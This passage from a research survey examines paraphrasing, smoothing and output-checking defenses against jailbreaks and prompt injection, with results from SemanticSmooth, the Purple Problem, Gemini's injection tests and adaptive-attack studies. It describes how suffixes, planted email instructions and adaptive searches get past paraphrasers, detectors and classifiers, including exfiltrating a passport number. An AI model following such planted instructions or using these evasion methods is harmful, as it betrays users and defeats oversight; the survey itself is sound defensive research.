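Off-topic replies stop the attacker, but they suggest that the summary often worked by losing the request rather than making it plain enough to refuse, as intended. An honest user whose request was lost would also get a useless answer. Lu, Yan and colleagues noticed the same problem with GCG suffixes, and believe that summarizing deletes part of the user's question along with the suffix.

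Summarizing also made a set of handwritten attack prompts more successful on five of the eight models. These prompts told the model never to refuse or to act as if it were in a developer mode. Their success rate rose from 25% to 51% on GPT-3.5 and from 4% to 40% on Llama 3. The models may have learned to refuse these well-known prompts in their original wording, in which case a summary would disguise them, as rewording did for old jailbreaks on the November version of GPT-3.5.

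### Attacks on the voting system

Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against the defended models, so both searches could adapt to the models' behavior.

| Defense | PAIR on Vicuna | AutoDAN on Vicuna | PAIR on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% | 52% |
| Single paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 48% | 56% | 36% |
| Vote, spelling corrected | 68% | 84% | 50% |
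| Vote, paraphrases | 64% | 66% | 38% |
| Vote, summaries | 38% | 46% | 26% |
| Vote, learned policy | 34% | 42% | 20% |

The undefended rates are lower here than in the transfer test, probably because that test mostly reused prompts that had already worked. A single paraphrase stopped few of these attacks, lowering PAIR's success on Vicuna by 6 points, or three requests out of 50. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing gave Vicuna no protection once PAIR could query the defended system. Spell-checking had seemed to stop almost half of the PAIR attacks in the transfer test, but here it stopped only four out of 50.

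The learned policy cut PAIR's success by more than half, to 34%. The test used only 50 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%. That is well below the 56% to 81% range for a single paraphrase, so the policy's advantage over paraphrasing is unlikely to be luck. It beat summarizing everything by only two requests, which could easily be chance. The better reason to prefer it to summarizing is that it does less damage to benign prompts.

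PAIR and AutoDAN are adaptive attacks in a limited sense. They targeted the defended system but included no strategy for defeating a policy or a vote. AutoDAN is also hard to adapt to a defense with several stages, which is why Wang and colleagues had not tried it.

An attacker who knew how the defense worked could target the policy. If a jailbreak looked enough like an ordinary instruction, the policy would mostly correct its spelling or change its tense, and the table shows that spell-checking gives little protection. The policy consists of a publicly available text encoder and one trained layer, so an attacker could build a similar one and practice on it. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against trained detectors in much the same way. Neither paper tested this attack on SemanticSmooth, so it is hard to know how much protection would remain.

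The judge is another weak point. If the model begins its reply with an apology and then gives the harmful answer, the judge might count the reply as a refusal. The defense could then select that reply after the vote and send it to the attacker. Ji and colleagues might not have noticed such cases, because they used GPT-3.5 both to judge replies inside the defense and to score the attacks. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the general concern that if a smoothing defense uses a second model to judge or paraphrase, the defender has to protect that model too.

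SemanticSmooth also takes a lot of computation. It makes 30 calls for each prompt, with ten to reword it, ten to answer the copies and ten to judge the replies. A single paraphrase needs one call to reword the prompt and one to answer it. Many of SemanticSmooth's calls can run at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

### Newer tests

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the experiment in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, which presents a competing defense. They tested SemanticSmooth on four models and added AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines different jailbreak strategies. The table gives their results for SemanticSmooth with a learned policy on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and the more recent Qwen2.5.

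| Test | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, SemanticSmooth | Qwen2.5, no defense | Qwen2.5, SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transfer | 95.2% | 2.2% | 19.4% | 2.4% |
| PAIR, transfer | 98% | 22% | 32% | 14% |
| PAIR, run against the defense | – | 28% | – | 16% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, transfer | 80% | 44% | 60% | 46% |
| Instructions followed | 38.1% | 35.4% | 61.6% | 56.2% |

The results for GCG and PAIR are close to the original ones, which makes the original results more credible, since Lin and colleagues had no reason to favor a rival method. The policy did much worse against AutoDAN-Turbo. On Qwen2.5, it stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks that had worked, even though AutoDAN-Turbo had prepared its prompts without the defense in place.

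Lin and colleagues' method combines SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth. It first changes random characters in each copy, as SmoothLLM does, or random words, and then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewordings. If the vote favors answering, the system answers the user's original question, so an honest user doesn't get a reply to a garbled version. On Vicuna, the success rate fell to 22% for PAIR run against the defense and to 38% for AutoDAN-Turbo, modest improvements over SemanticSmooth. With ten copies, a query took 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and stopped GCG almost as well on Llama 2, but Lin and colleagues report results for that version only against GCG.

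Each of these success rates is for a single attack, but a real attacker can switch between several. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested SemanticSmooth on a model that reads both text and images. They used eleven attacks, which disguise a request as, for example, set theory, computer code or text inside a picture. On average, an attack succeeded 23.5% of the time with five reworded copies and 22.0% with ten. But an attacker who could try all eleven succeeded on 81% of the requests with five copies and 83% with ten. Different attacks worked on different requests, so slightly weakening most of them didn't help against an attacker who could try them all.

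Repeating one attack works similarly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested an attacker who keeps submitting new variants of the same request. In one set of runs against SemanticSmooth, 3.7% of single attempts succeeded, but within 100 attempts the attacker got an answer to 67% of the requests. A defender would have to notice and stop the repeated attempts, which SemanticSmooth doesn't do.

Pratap and colleagues' audit of six newer models helps explain why voting adds so little against readable jailbreaks. They made seven reworded copies of each prompt and found that the copies tended to succeed or fail together. When all the copies keep the same story and the model complies with each one, voting can't correct the error.

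SemanticSmooth appeared to make the two vulnerable models easier to attack. The attack success rate rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite 4.1, though with 100 to 200 trials in each condition, both increases could be chance. SmoothLLM had a larger effect on Phi-4, raising the rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random character changes leave the story intact but make the text look less like the requests the model has learned to refuse. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the increase may partly reflect chance because it was the largest among 30 combinations of model and defense.

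A better judge wouldn't help when every answer is wrong. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, gave several defenses the plain request behind an encoded attack, which a real defense wouldn't have. This substantially improved a guard that screens prompts before the model answers. It made no difference to SemanticSmooth, whose judge can only choose among replies the model has already written.

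### What paraphrases reveal about suffixes

GCG suffixes look like random text, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment GPT-3.5 usually discarded them as garbled. Ji and colleagues found that Vicuna often treated them as instructions. They had it paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand:

| What the suffix became | Prompts |
|---|---|
| A request for a certain format, such as a poem | 25 |
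| A request to write the answer as code | 23 |
| A request for a certain tone | 17 |
| A role or scenario | 10 |
| A request for another language, such as Korean | 8 |
| Nothing readable, because Vicuna removed it | 17 |

In 83 of the 100 cases, the paraphrase contained a readable instruction where the suffix had been. Many of these instructions resemble techniques people use in handwritten jailbreaks. One suffix included fragments of words about laughter and mathematics. Vicuna paraphrased that prompt as a request for identity theft instructions that used mathematical concepts in a humorous way, and it replied to the original, garbled prompt by promising a humorous guide with equations.

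Ji and colleagues used human evaluators to test whether Vicuna's paraphrases reflected real information in the suffixes or only meaning read into noise. Each evaluator read the paraphrases of two prompts that made the same harmful request with different suffixes. They also read the model's reply to one of the original prompts and guessed which prompt had produced it. They were right 74% of the time with paraphrases, 68% with summaries and 62% with spell-checked versions, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paraphrases therefore captured something in the suffixes that also influenced the replies.

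*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) also found evidence that models can read such text. It turned ordinary passages into strings that look like noise to people, then had models answer questions about them. The models kept 82% of their usual accuracy on one set of questions and 62% on another.

This complicates the idea that paraphrasing works by removing the attack. Vicuna's paraphrases kept some version of most suffixes, yet voting over ten of them reduced GCG's success rate to 12%. If a request for a poem or a cheerful tone were enough to make Vicuna comply, the attack should have succeeded much more often, so the exact tokens must have had an effect that the readable version lacks. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It attributes the effect of GCG suffixes to their strong influence on the model's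 attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a prompt affects the reply. Meaning and tokens could both matter, with a suffix's meaning shaping the content of the reply and its unusual tokens preventing a refusal.

Rewriters can treat the same adversarial suffix differently. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the suffix was attached to a request for a plan to break into a government database. GPT-3.5's paraphrase dropped the suffix, while Vicuna's turned it into a request for a humorous tone and the style of a fake software project's documentation. Vicuna refused both versions. When Vicuna only replaced words with synonyms, most of the suffix survived, and Vicuna answered the request.

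A paraphraser that turns an adversarial suffix into coherent text can also hide the attack from other defenses. Paraphrasing with Vicuna lowered the average perplexity of GCG prompts from 8.29 to 3.42, close to the 2.95 for the same kind of request without a suffix. A perplexity filter placed after the paraphraser would therefore miss many suffixes it could have caught in the original prompt.

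## The Purple Problem and attackers who know about the paraphraser

When a harmful answer gets past a defense, it can be hard to tell whether the developers defined harm badly or the system failed to enforce a good definition. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed the first possibility by replacing harm with an unambiguous rule: the model must never write "purple" or "Purple".

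The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 3,552 questions containing the word "purple", such as which NBA team wears purple, and set aside 285 for testing. They then asked the questions to three open models with 7 billion parameters: Vicuna, Llama-2-chat and Llama-IT (a version of the first Llama trained to follow instructions).

Results are reported as the defense success rate, which is the share of an attack's prompts that get a safe answer, or 100% minus the attack success rate. A defense has to withstand every attack, so its success rate against any single attack is only an upper limit on how good it is.

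Before fine-tuning, the models avoided the word "purple" on 11% to 15% of the questions. Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without, so that it learned to prefer the one without. Afterward, all three models avoided the word on 100% of the questions. When asked what color red and blue make, Llama-IT described a color in between the two.

With a GCG suffix attached, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time, although finding the suffix took more work than before. For Llama-IT, the attack used a 100-token suffix and 500 search steps, up from 20 tokens and 100 steps.

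Kim and colleagues next trained the models on examples with suffixes. The retrained models resisted 100% of new suffixes made for their earlier versions, but only between 0% and 8.7% of those found by searching against the new versions. For Llama-2-chat, the search succeeded only without the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message, and users of hosted chatbots usually can't remove that formatting.

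### What the paraphraser added

Kim and colleagues also put ChatGPT in front of the fine-tuned models as a paraphraser. The table gives the defense success rates.

| Model | Ordinary questions | With a GCG suffix | Attack that takes the paraphraser into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 99.6% | 17.9% |

The defense's 99.6% against ordinary suffixes corresponds to one failure in 285 questions. For the last column, Kim and colleagues wrote the input to influence both the paraphraser and the protected model. They reused suffixes that already worked on the fine-tuned models and didn't need ChatGPT's parameters. The earlier white-box test by Jain and colleagues had required a gradient search on an open paraphraser.

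Paraphrasing still stopped some attacks. Without a paraphraser, the suffixes beat the fine-tuned models at least 96.5% of the time, while the new attack beat the combined system 62% to 90% of the time. But Kim and colleagues describe only one way of addressing the paraphraser, and an attacker could try others on the questions where that one failed.

A perplexity filter did no better. It stopped every ordinary suffix, but its score fell to between 0% and 24.2% when Kim and colleagues added enough predictable text to lower the prompt's average perplexity. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, which checks a few tokens at a time, might have caught this version of the attack.

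Kim and colleagues argue that a defense that can't enforce a rule this simple is unlikely to enforce a complicated one about harm. That doesn't quite follow, because the Purple Problem is harder than refusing harmful requests in two ways. First, every test question contains the forbidden word, so the model has to avoid repeating something it has just read. Second, ChatGPT has no reason to refuse to paraphrase a question about purple, whereas GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase harmful requests, which gave the defender another chance to stop the attack. The experiment therefore tests rewording without that extra protection. It does show that an attacker can get a suffix through a chatbot paraphraser by addressing the paraphraser directly, and this method doesn't depend on the subject being a color.

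### The rewriter and the model as one target

A chatbot can paraphrase because it can follow instructions, but the text it paraphrases can contain instructions too. The developer can tell the chatbot to treat that text only as material to paraphrase, but this doesn't guarantee that it will.

Let A be the set of all texts that make the protected model f break its rule. Without a paraphraser, the attacker needs an input x that belongs to A. With one, the attacker needs an x for which T(x) belongs to A. The defense is complete only if

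T(x) ∉ A for every possible x.

A general chatbot can write almost any text if asked in the right way, so it can probably write some member of A. The condition would hold if A were empty, but then f would be safe without a paraphraser. Paraphrasing therefore leaves all of f's weaknesses in place and makes them harder to reach. An attacker can treat f(T(x)) as one larger language model that takes text and returns text, and attack it like any other.

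The larger model may well be harder to attack, because one input has to work on both parts. How much harder depends on how easily an attacker can influence T. A defender might hope to make that difficult by keeping T secret, randomizing it, or training it not to follow instructions.

### Would a secret or random rewriter help?

Keeping the paraphraser secret helps most against attackers who reuse public suffixes, since they won't try to get around a defense they don't know about. But Kim and colleagues' attack required knowing little more than that a paraphraser was there. An attacker could guess that, or write every input as if there were one.

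People can also beat defenses they know nothing about. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to plant instructions that an AI agent would follow. The organizers hid the names of the models and didn't tell participants that there might be defenses, but participants still beat every challenge. Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, follow an old principle of cryptography in assuming that the attacker knows the whole design.

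A random rewriter makes it harder to predict what f will receive. This could defeat an attack that needs an exact string, but much less so one that works through meaning, because a paraphraser that understands a request on one run will usually understand it on the next. Randomness also gives a persistent attacker more chances. If an input gets through with probability p on each run, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

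1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the runs are independent, an input that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. But someone who plants text in an email may get only one attempt, so randomness could help the defender more in that case.

The attacker can also prepare for many paraphrases at once, as attackers did against randomized image defenses by averaging over random draws. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests this on systems that search a collection of documents. The attacker plants a passage for the system to retrieve in response to a particular query, and the defender paraphrases the query. Paraphrasing usually reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than 10%. When the researchers optimized the passage for the average of several paraphrases and tested it on different ones, the attack did as well as before or better. The defender reworded only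 the user's query and not the attacker's text, so the result applies only partly to a paraphraser that rewords the attack itself.

### Rewriters trained not to follow instructions

Training the rewriter is the most promising of the three replies. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy a document but leave out any planted instructions instead of following them. They inserted instructions from unrelated tasks at various positions in ordinary texts and used the original texts as the correct outputs. The filter also receives the user's request, which helps it keep harmless instructions that the user needs, such as the items on a to-do list.

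The researchers tested the filter with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. The two strongest standard attacks succeeded about 42% of the time without a defense and at most 0.2% of the time with the filter. They did not test optimized attacks such as GCG, and they concede that the most sophisticated attacks might get through.

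Walter and colleagues use a general language model as the rewriter and check whether someone has tampered with it. Before each rewrite, their system adds a harmless instruction about cleaning windows to the document. The rewriter should remove it along with any other instructions. If it is still there afterward, something in the document has probably stopped the rewriter from removing instructions, and the agent halts. A second check looks for any remaining instructions.

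In tests by Walter and colleagues, no standard AgentDojo attack got through. A strong attacker still succeeded 15% of the time by describing a procedure without phrasing it as a command. An attacker might also find a way to influence the rewriter without protecting the control sentence, though Walter and colleagues argue this would be difficult.

The defense removed harmless sentences beginning with phrases such as "Please note that". GPT-4o completed only 56% of the ordinary tasks with this defense, compared with 79% with PromptGuard, a lighter detector.

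The tool in *CommandSans* deletes text instead of paraphrasing it. It decides token by token which parts of a document are instructions to an AI system and removes them. Because it can't generate text, an attacker can't make it write a suffix, but they can still look for one that it fails to delete.

These filters work on documents, where an instruction to the AI is usually out of place. In a chat, the user's instruction is the whole message, so a filter that deleted instructions would leave nothing to answer. A rewriter for chat prompts has to understand each instruction well enough to restate it without acting on it. Translation models come close to this, since they aren't trained to obey the text they translate. Bhandari and Chen's search still found edits that survived translation and fooled the classifier. A rewriter that doesn't act on instructions therefore prevents the easiest attack,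 but an attacker can still search for another.

### Checking the answer instead

A simple solution to the Purple Problem is to search each finished answer for the word "purple" and withhold any answer that contains it. This works whatever the attacker sent and whatever the paraphraser and model did with it, which is why Kim and colleagues favor output checking. A defense that works on prompts has to predict which ones will lead to a forbidden answer, and attackers can exploit its errors.

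Kim and colleagues tested the idea on DecodingTrust, a real benchmark that counts an answer as toxic if an automated service called Perspective API scores it above 0.5. They used the same service as a filter and replaced toxic answers with an apology. For five models, the share of toxic answers fell from between 32% and 92% to zero, and scores on ordinary reading questions didn't change. The zero was inevitable because the filter and the benchmark used the same test. They point out that, for the same reason, such benchmarks can't show whether the definition of toxicity is any good.

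Users have to wait while the check runs. Chatbots normally display an answer as they write it, but a system that may reject the whole answer has to finish it before showing any of it. If the checker rejects a share r of answers and the system generates a new one after each rejection, the system needs 1/(1 − r) attempts on average. That is 1.1 attempts if r is 10% and 2.8 if r is 64%.

Kim and colleagues ran the classifier from HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, on Llama-2-chat's answers to ordinary reading questions, and it rejected 64.3% of them. For example, it labeled "Switzerland and the Netherlands" harmful as an answer to a question about where Huguenot emigrants first went. With the classifier filtering its answers, the model's score for correct answers fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. The classifier's developers had trained it to judge replies to attacks, which may explain these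 errors, but a defender who used it as a general filter would have made the chatbot much less useful.

A checker can also miss violations even when its rule seems clear. After training with suffixes, Llama-2-chat avoided "purple" so consistently that the researchers could at first elicit the word only in strange mixtures of capital and lowercase letters. Any reader would recognize the word, but the rule lists only two spellings. If the defender ignored capitalization, an attacker might ask for the letters one at a time or for the word in French.

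Kim and colleagues found that the first round of fine-tuning, which used only English examples, also taught the models to avoid "violet", the French for purple, on more than 98% of French questions. The second round, which trained the models against suffixes, reduced this to 68% for Llama-IT, 73% for Llama-2-chat and 25% for Vicuna. The further training to avoid the word "purple" seems to have made the models worse at extending the rule to French.

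Harm can't be defined by a list of words, so a real checker is usually another trained model, which attackers can fool. Nasr and colleagues warn that safety classifiers have this weakness whether they grade experiments or guard a product. An attacker may be able to make f write an answer that the checker misreads, in which case f and the checker also form a single target. The attacker has less freedom than with a paraphraser, because the answer has to get past the checker and still be useful, though an answer in code might do both.

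Checking works best where developers can state the rule exactly, as they sometimes can for an agent's actions. For example, a program can verify that an email is going only to an approved address without interpreting any language. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift toward enforcing such fixed rules outside the model. Several of these systems reportedly stop nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Someone still has to decide which actions to allow, and a rule strict enough to be safe may block legitimate tasks.

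### Stronger attacks on published defenses

The fall from nearly 100% to between 10% and 38% in the Purple Problem is typical when an attacker adapts to a defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses in October 2025, and most of them also became much less effective. None of the twelve paraphrases its input. Three add instructions or reminders to the prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker.

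Their main attack on agents was an automated search. A language model proposes a text to plant, the defended system runs with it, and another model scores the result from 1 to 10. The first model then uses the best attempts and their scores to write new ones, for up to 800 queries. The table compares this search with a fixed attack from AgentDojo, using two models from 2025.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
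|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Marking the untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

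PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack every time on Gemini, but the search got past them in most scenarios. PIGuard was the most robust, although it also cut the number of ordinary tasks Gemini could complete by almost half. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a defense that did nothing would get a perfect score if tested on that model with only the fixed attack.

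The defenses also add very little time to the attack. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries with no defense, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard.

The two defenses that rely on hidden information are the most like a paraphraser, because each has a language model read the attacker's text an extra time. Once the search was given the information that MELON compares two runs of the agent, it found texts that affected the two runs differently. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. The attack found texts that passed this check and still redirected the protected model. In both cases, one text affected two readings differently, which is also what an attacker needs to do to get past a paraphraser.

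A smaller study from March 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), did include paraphrasing among the eight defenses it tested. Its attacks got past each defense more than half the time on 100 test cases. The attack on the paraphraser follows Jain and colleagues' plan, using one optimized string to target the agent and a second to make the paraphraser reproduce the first.

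| Attack | Vicuna agent | Llama 3 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction alone, no defense | 56% | 9% |
| With a string made for the undefended agent, after paraphrasing | 53% | 8% |
| With strings made for the agent and the paraphraser, after paraphrasing | 79% | 54% |

Paraphrasing seems to have removed whatever the ordinary strings added, since the attack then worked about as well as the planted instruction alone. The adapted strings worked far better on both agents, and on Llama 3 they raised the success rate to six times the rate with no string and no defense.

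Zhan and colleagues needed the parameters of both the agent and the paraphraser, and used the same underlying model for both, which may have made the search easier. Kim and colleagues had gotten past ChatGPT without its parameters, so a defender can't count on hidden parameters to keep attackers out.

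## Paraphrasing retrieved text against prompt injection

Instead of paraphrasing the user's request, a defender can paraphrase the text an assistant retrieves. Google DeepMind tested this on its Gemini models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, published in May 2025. In the email version of the test, a user who mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation asks Gemini to summarize the latest email. Gemini calls a function to fetch the email, which the attacker wrote and which contains a hidden instruction to send the passport number to the attacker's address. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email-sending function with that address and the correct passport number.

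The attacker doesn't know the passport number or anything else in the conversation, so the same email has to work on many users. The researchers tuned each attack on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on 500 others. In the calendar version, the attacker shares an event with the user, and the attack succeeds if Gemini copies the number into the event's description.

With the defense in place, a second language model paraphrases the email or event before Gemini reads it. The user's request and the earlier conversation reach Gemini unchanged.

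### What the paraphraser stopped

Three automated searches generated the hidden instructions. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes an instruction and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the attacker's function call. Beam Search starts with a plain instruction and adds random tokens to the end, keeping those that raise this probability. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) uses only Gemini's replies and selects for instructions that produce something close to the intended function call.

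The table gives the success rate of the best instruction from each search, before and after paraphrasing. It includes a smaller test on Gemma 2, an open model from Google.

| Model and scenario | Type of attack | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, email | Transfer | 97.6% → 1% | 84.4% → 0% | 82.4% → 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, email | Transfer | 98.2% → 0% | 99.4% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 36.4% |
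| Gemma 2, email | Transfer | 76% → 3% | 96% → 17% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, calendar | Transfer | 96.8% → 53.0% | 98.6% → 17.6% | 100% → 77.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, calendar | Adaptive | 96.8% → 31.2% | 98.6% → 4.8% | 100% → 95.2% |

On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing stopped almost all Actor-Critic and Beam Search attacks, but TAP still succeeded more than a third of the time. This conflicts with the researchers' statement that paraphrasing brought success close to zero across all attacks. Beam Search relies on random tokens, which a paraphraser tends to drop, as it does with GCG suffixes. TAP produces ordinary English, such as a notice about urgent server maintenance, which a faithful paraphrase can preserve. However, Actor-Critic also produces readable English, so readability doesn't fully explain the difference.

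The defense did much worse on Gemini 2.0. The scenario also changed from email to calendar, so the newer model may not be the only reason. The researchers found that several defenses ranked differently on the two models, and they recommend retesting with each new version.

When TAP ran against the defended system, its success rate rose from 77.4% to 95.2%, and the search needed only about 1,080 queries. The other two searches did worse when run against the defended system than when their instructions were transferred to it. The researchers suspect that the defense makes the feedback too noisy for these searches without making Gemini safer, much as some image defenses hid useful gradients. An attacker can use whichever method works best, and the paraphraser lowered TAP's success rate by less than 5 points.

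Rewording can also strengthen an instruction. The researchers translated TAP's instructions for the undefended Gemini 2.0 into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. About 74% of the instructions became less effective, especially those that had worked best. Some weak ones became more effective, and the gains were largest in Chinese.

### Paraphrasing compared with Gemini's other defenses

The researchers tested seven other defenses on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario. The table gives the success rate of the strongest of the three attacks against each defense.

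| Defense | Best transfer attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Marking the untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Asking Gemini whether it sees an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
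| Classifier that reads only the request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Paraphrasing was one of the weakest defenses. The two best don't change the retrieved text. One adds a warning telling Gemini not to reveal the user's private information. The other asks a separate model, which isn't shown the event, whether Gemini's response makes sense given the user's request. If the user asks for a summary of a meeting and Gemini tries to edit the meeting, the attack is easy to spot.

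Both defenses suit this scenario unusually well. The warning would get in the way when users want an assistant to share private information, for example to book a flight. If a user asked Gemini to forward certain emails, an attacker could change the recipient, and the classifier would still label the forwarding as reasonable. The researchers say that these defenses probably overfit to the simple attacks in the test.

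Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks like these, which cut their success rate by about 47% on average. TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario, but adding the warning reduced this to 6.2%.

### Refusals and delay

If the paraphraser refuses to reword a malicious email, the attack does not reach Gemini. GPT-3.5's refusals sometimes blocked attacks this way in Jain and colleagues' test. But the Gemini researchers warn that a paraphraser with stricter rules than the main model could cause problems, presumably by refusing to paraphrase harmless text.

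A refusal does more harm with retrieved text than with a chat prompt, because it also removes the rest of the document. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot reads a page of fifty reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction. If the paraphraser refuses to paraphrase the page, the chatbot loses the other forty-nine reviews. An attacker could trigger the refusal on purpose, just to keep the chatbot from reading the page.

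Paraphrasing also delays every answer, because the main model can't start until it has the reworded text. A classifier can check the original text while the main model is already working, and the system can throw the answer away if the classifier finds an attack. If the paraphraser takes time t_T, the classifier t_C and the main model t_f, the user waits

t_T + t_f with a paraphraser, and max(t_C, t_f) with a parallel classifier.

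If paraphrasing took two seconds, classifying one second and the model's response three seconds, the user would wait five seconds with the paraphraser, which must finish before the model starts, and three with the classifier, which can run at the same time as the model. An agent would still have to wait for the classifier before acting, since some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

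Paraphrasing takes longer for longer documents because the paraphraser has to rewrite the whole text, whereas a classifier may need to produce only one word. An agent that reads ten documents in turn would wait for the paraphraser ten times. A smaller paraphraser would usually be faster, but the Gemini researchers expect a less capable one to lose more detail.

### Exact words and numbers

Paraphrasing didn't make Gemini's summaries worse. The researchers combined 1,000 spam emails, none containing planted instructions, with ten different prompts and had an internal Google rating model score the resulting 10,000 summaries. With paraphrasing, the average score rose from 0.287 to 0.305 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 for Pro. Both increases are small next to the standard deviation of about 0.08. The researchers don't define the scale, so the scores are useful only for comparison.

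Summarization is an easy test, though, because a summary changes an email's wording anyway. The researchers caution that paraphrasing could significantly damage complicated or detailed text, which their data may not have included. A user might ask for a booking reference, the exact wording of a contract or the error in a piece of code, and one changed character could make the answer wrong. Users may notice when the assistant misunderstands a request they typed, but they can't tell that the paraphraser changed a date in an email they haven't read.

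*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) measured this drawback on seven tasks. In each test, GPT-4 had to do one task on a piece of text. The attacker added a fake answer to that task at the end of the text, followed by an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and then a different task. As a defense, GPT-4 first paraphrased the text, using the prompt "Paraphrase the following sentences."

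The attack score measures how well GPT-4 did the attacker's task, averaged over all seven possible tasks. GPT-4 averages 0.76 when a user asks for those tasks directly, so an attack score of 0.75 means the attack worked almost as well as a direct request.

| User's task | Attack score, before and after paraphrasing | Score on honest text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 0.76 → 0.06 | 0.73 → 0.77 |
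| Correcting grammar | 0.73 → 0.46 | 0.48 → 0.01 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.74 → 0.22 | 0.79 → 0.50 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.75 → 0.11 | 0.86 → 0.80 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.76 → 0.18 | 0.96 → 0.93 |
| Detecting spam | 0.76 → 0.25 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Summarizing | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.38 → 0.22 |

On average, paraphrasing cut the attack score from 0.75 to 0.21. The four other defenses meant to prevent the attack, such as putting the text in quotation marks or repeating the user's task after it, left average scores between 0.38 and 0.48. But paraphrasing also hurt performance the most on text without an attack, lowering the average score by 0.14, compared with 0.02 to 0.08 for the others. The attack was a fixed text that didn't adapt to the paraphraser.

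Paraphrasing hurts performance more when the task depends on the original wording. Performance on sentiment analysis fell only slightly, since that task needs only the general meaning. In grammar correction, a paraphraser that fixes a sentence leaves no errors to correct, and one that softens an insult makes hate speech harder to detect.

Paraphrasing may not have caused all of the losses. Putting quotation marks around the text reduced the grammar score to 0.00 without changing any words, so the format of GPT-4's replies may have affected the scoring. All five defenses lowered the summarizing score to between 0.22 and 0.24, so that loss probably has little to do with paraphrasing.

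### When the paraphraser follows the instruction

A chatbot that paraphrases an email also reads any instruction planted in it and may follow that instruction, as ChatGPT did in the Purple Problem. This could explain why, after paraphrasing, the benchmark's attack worked best on the grammar task. Suppose the planted instruction is to say whether a review is positive. If the paraphraser follows it and writes "positive", the main model has only that word to correct for grammar and returns "positive", as the attacker wanted. A model with a different task, such as comparing two sentences, would be less likely to repeat the word.

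A defender can limit the harm by giving the paraphraser only the email. Without the conversation or any tools, it can't reveal a passport number or send anything. It could still write a new instruction for the main model to follow.

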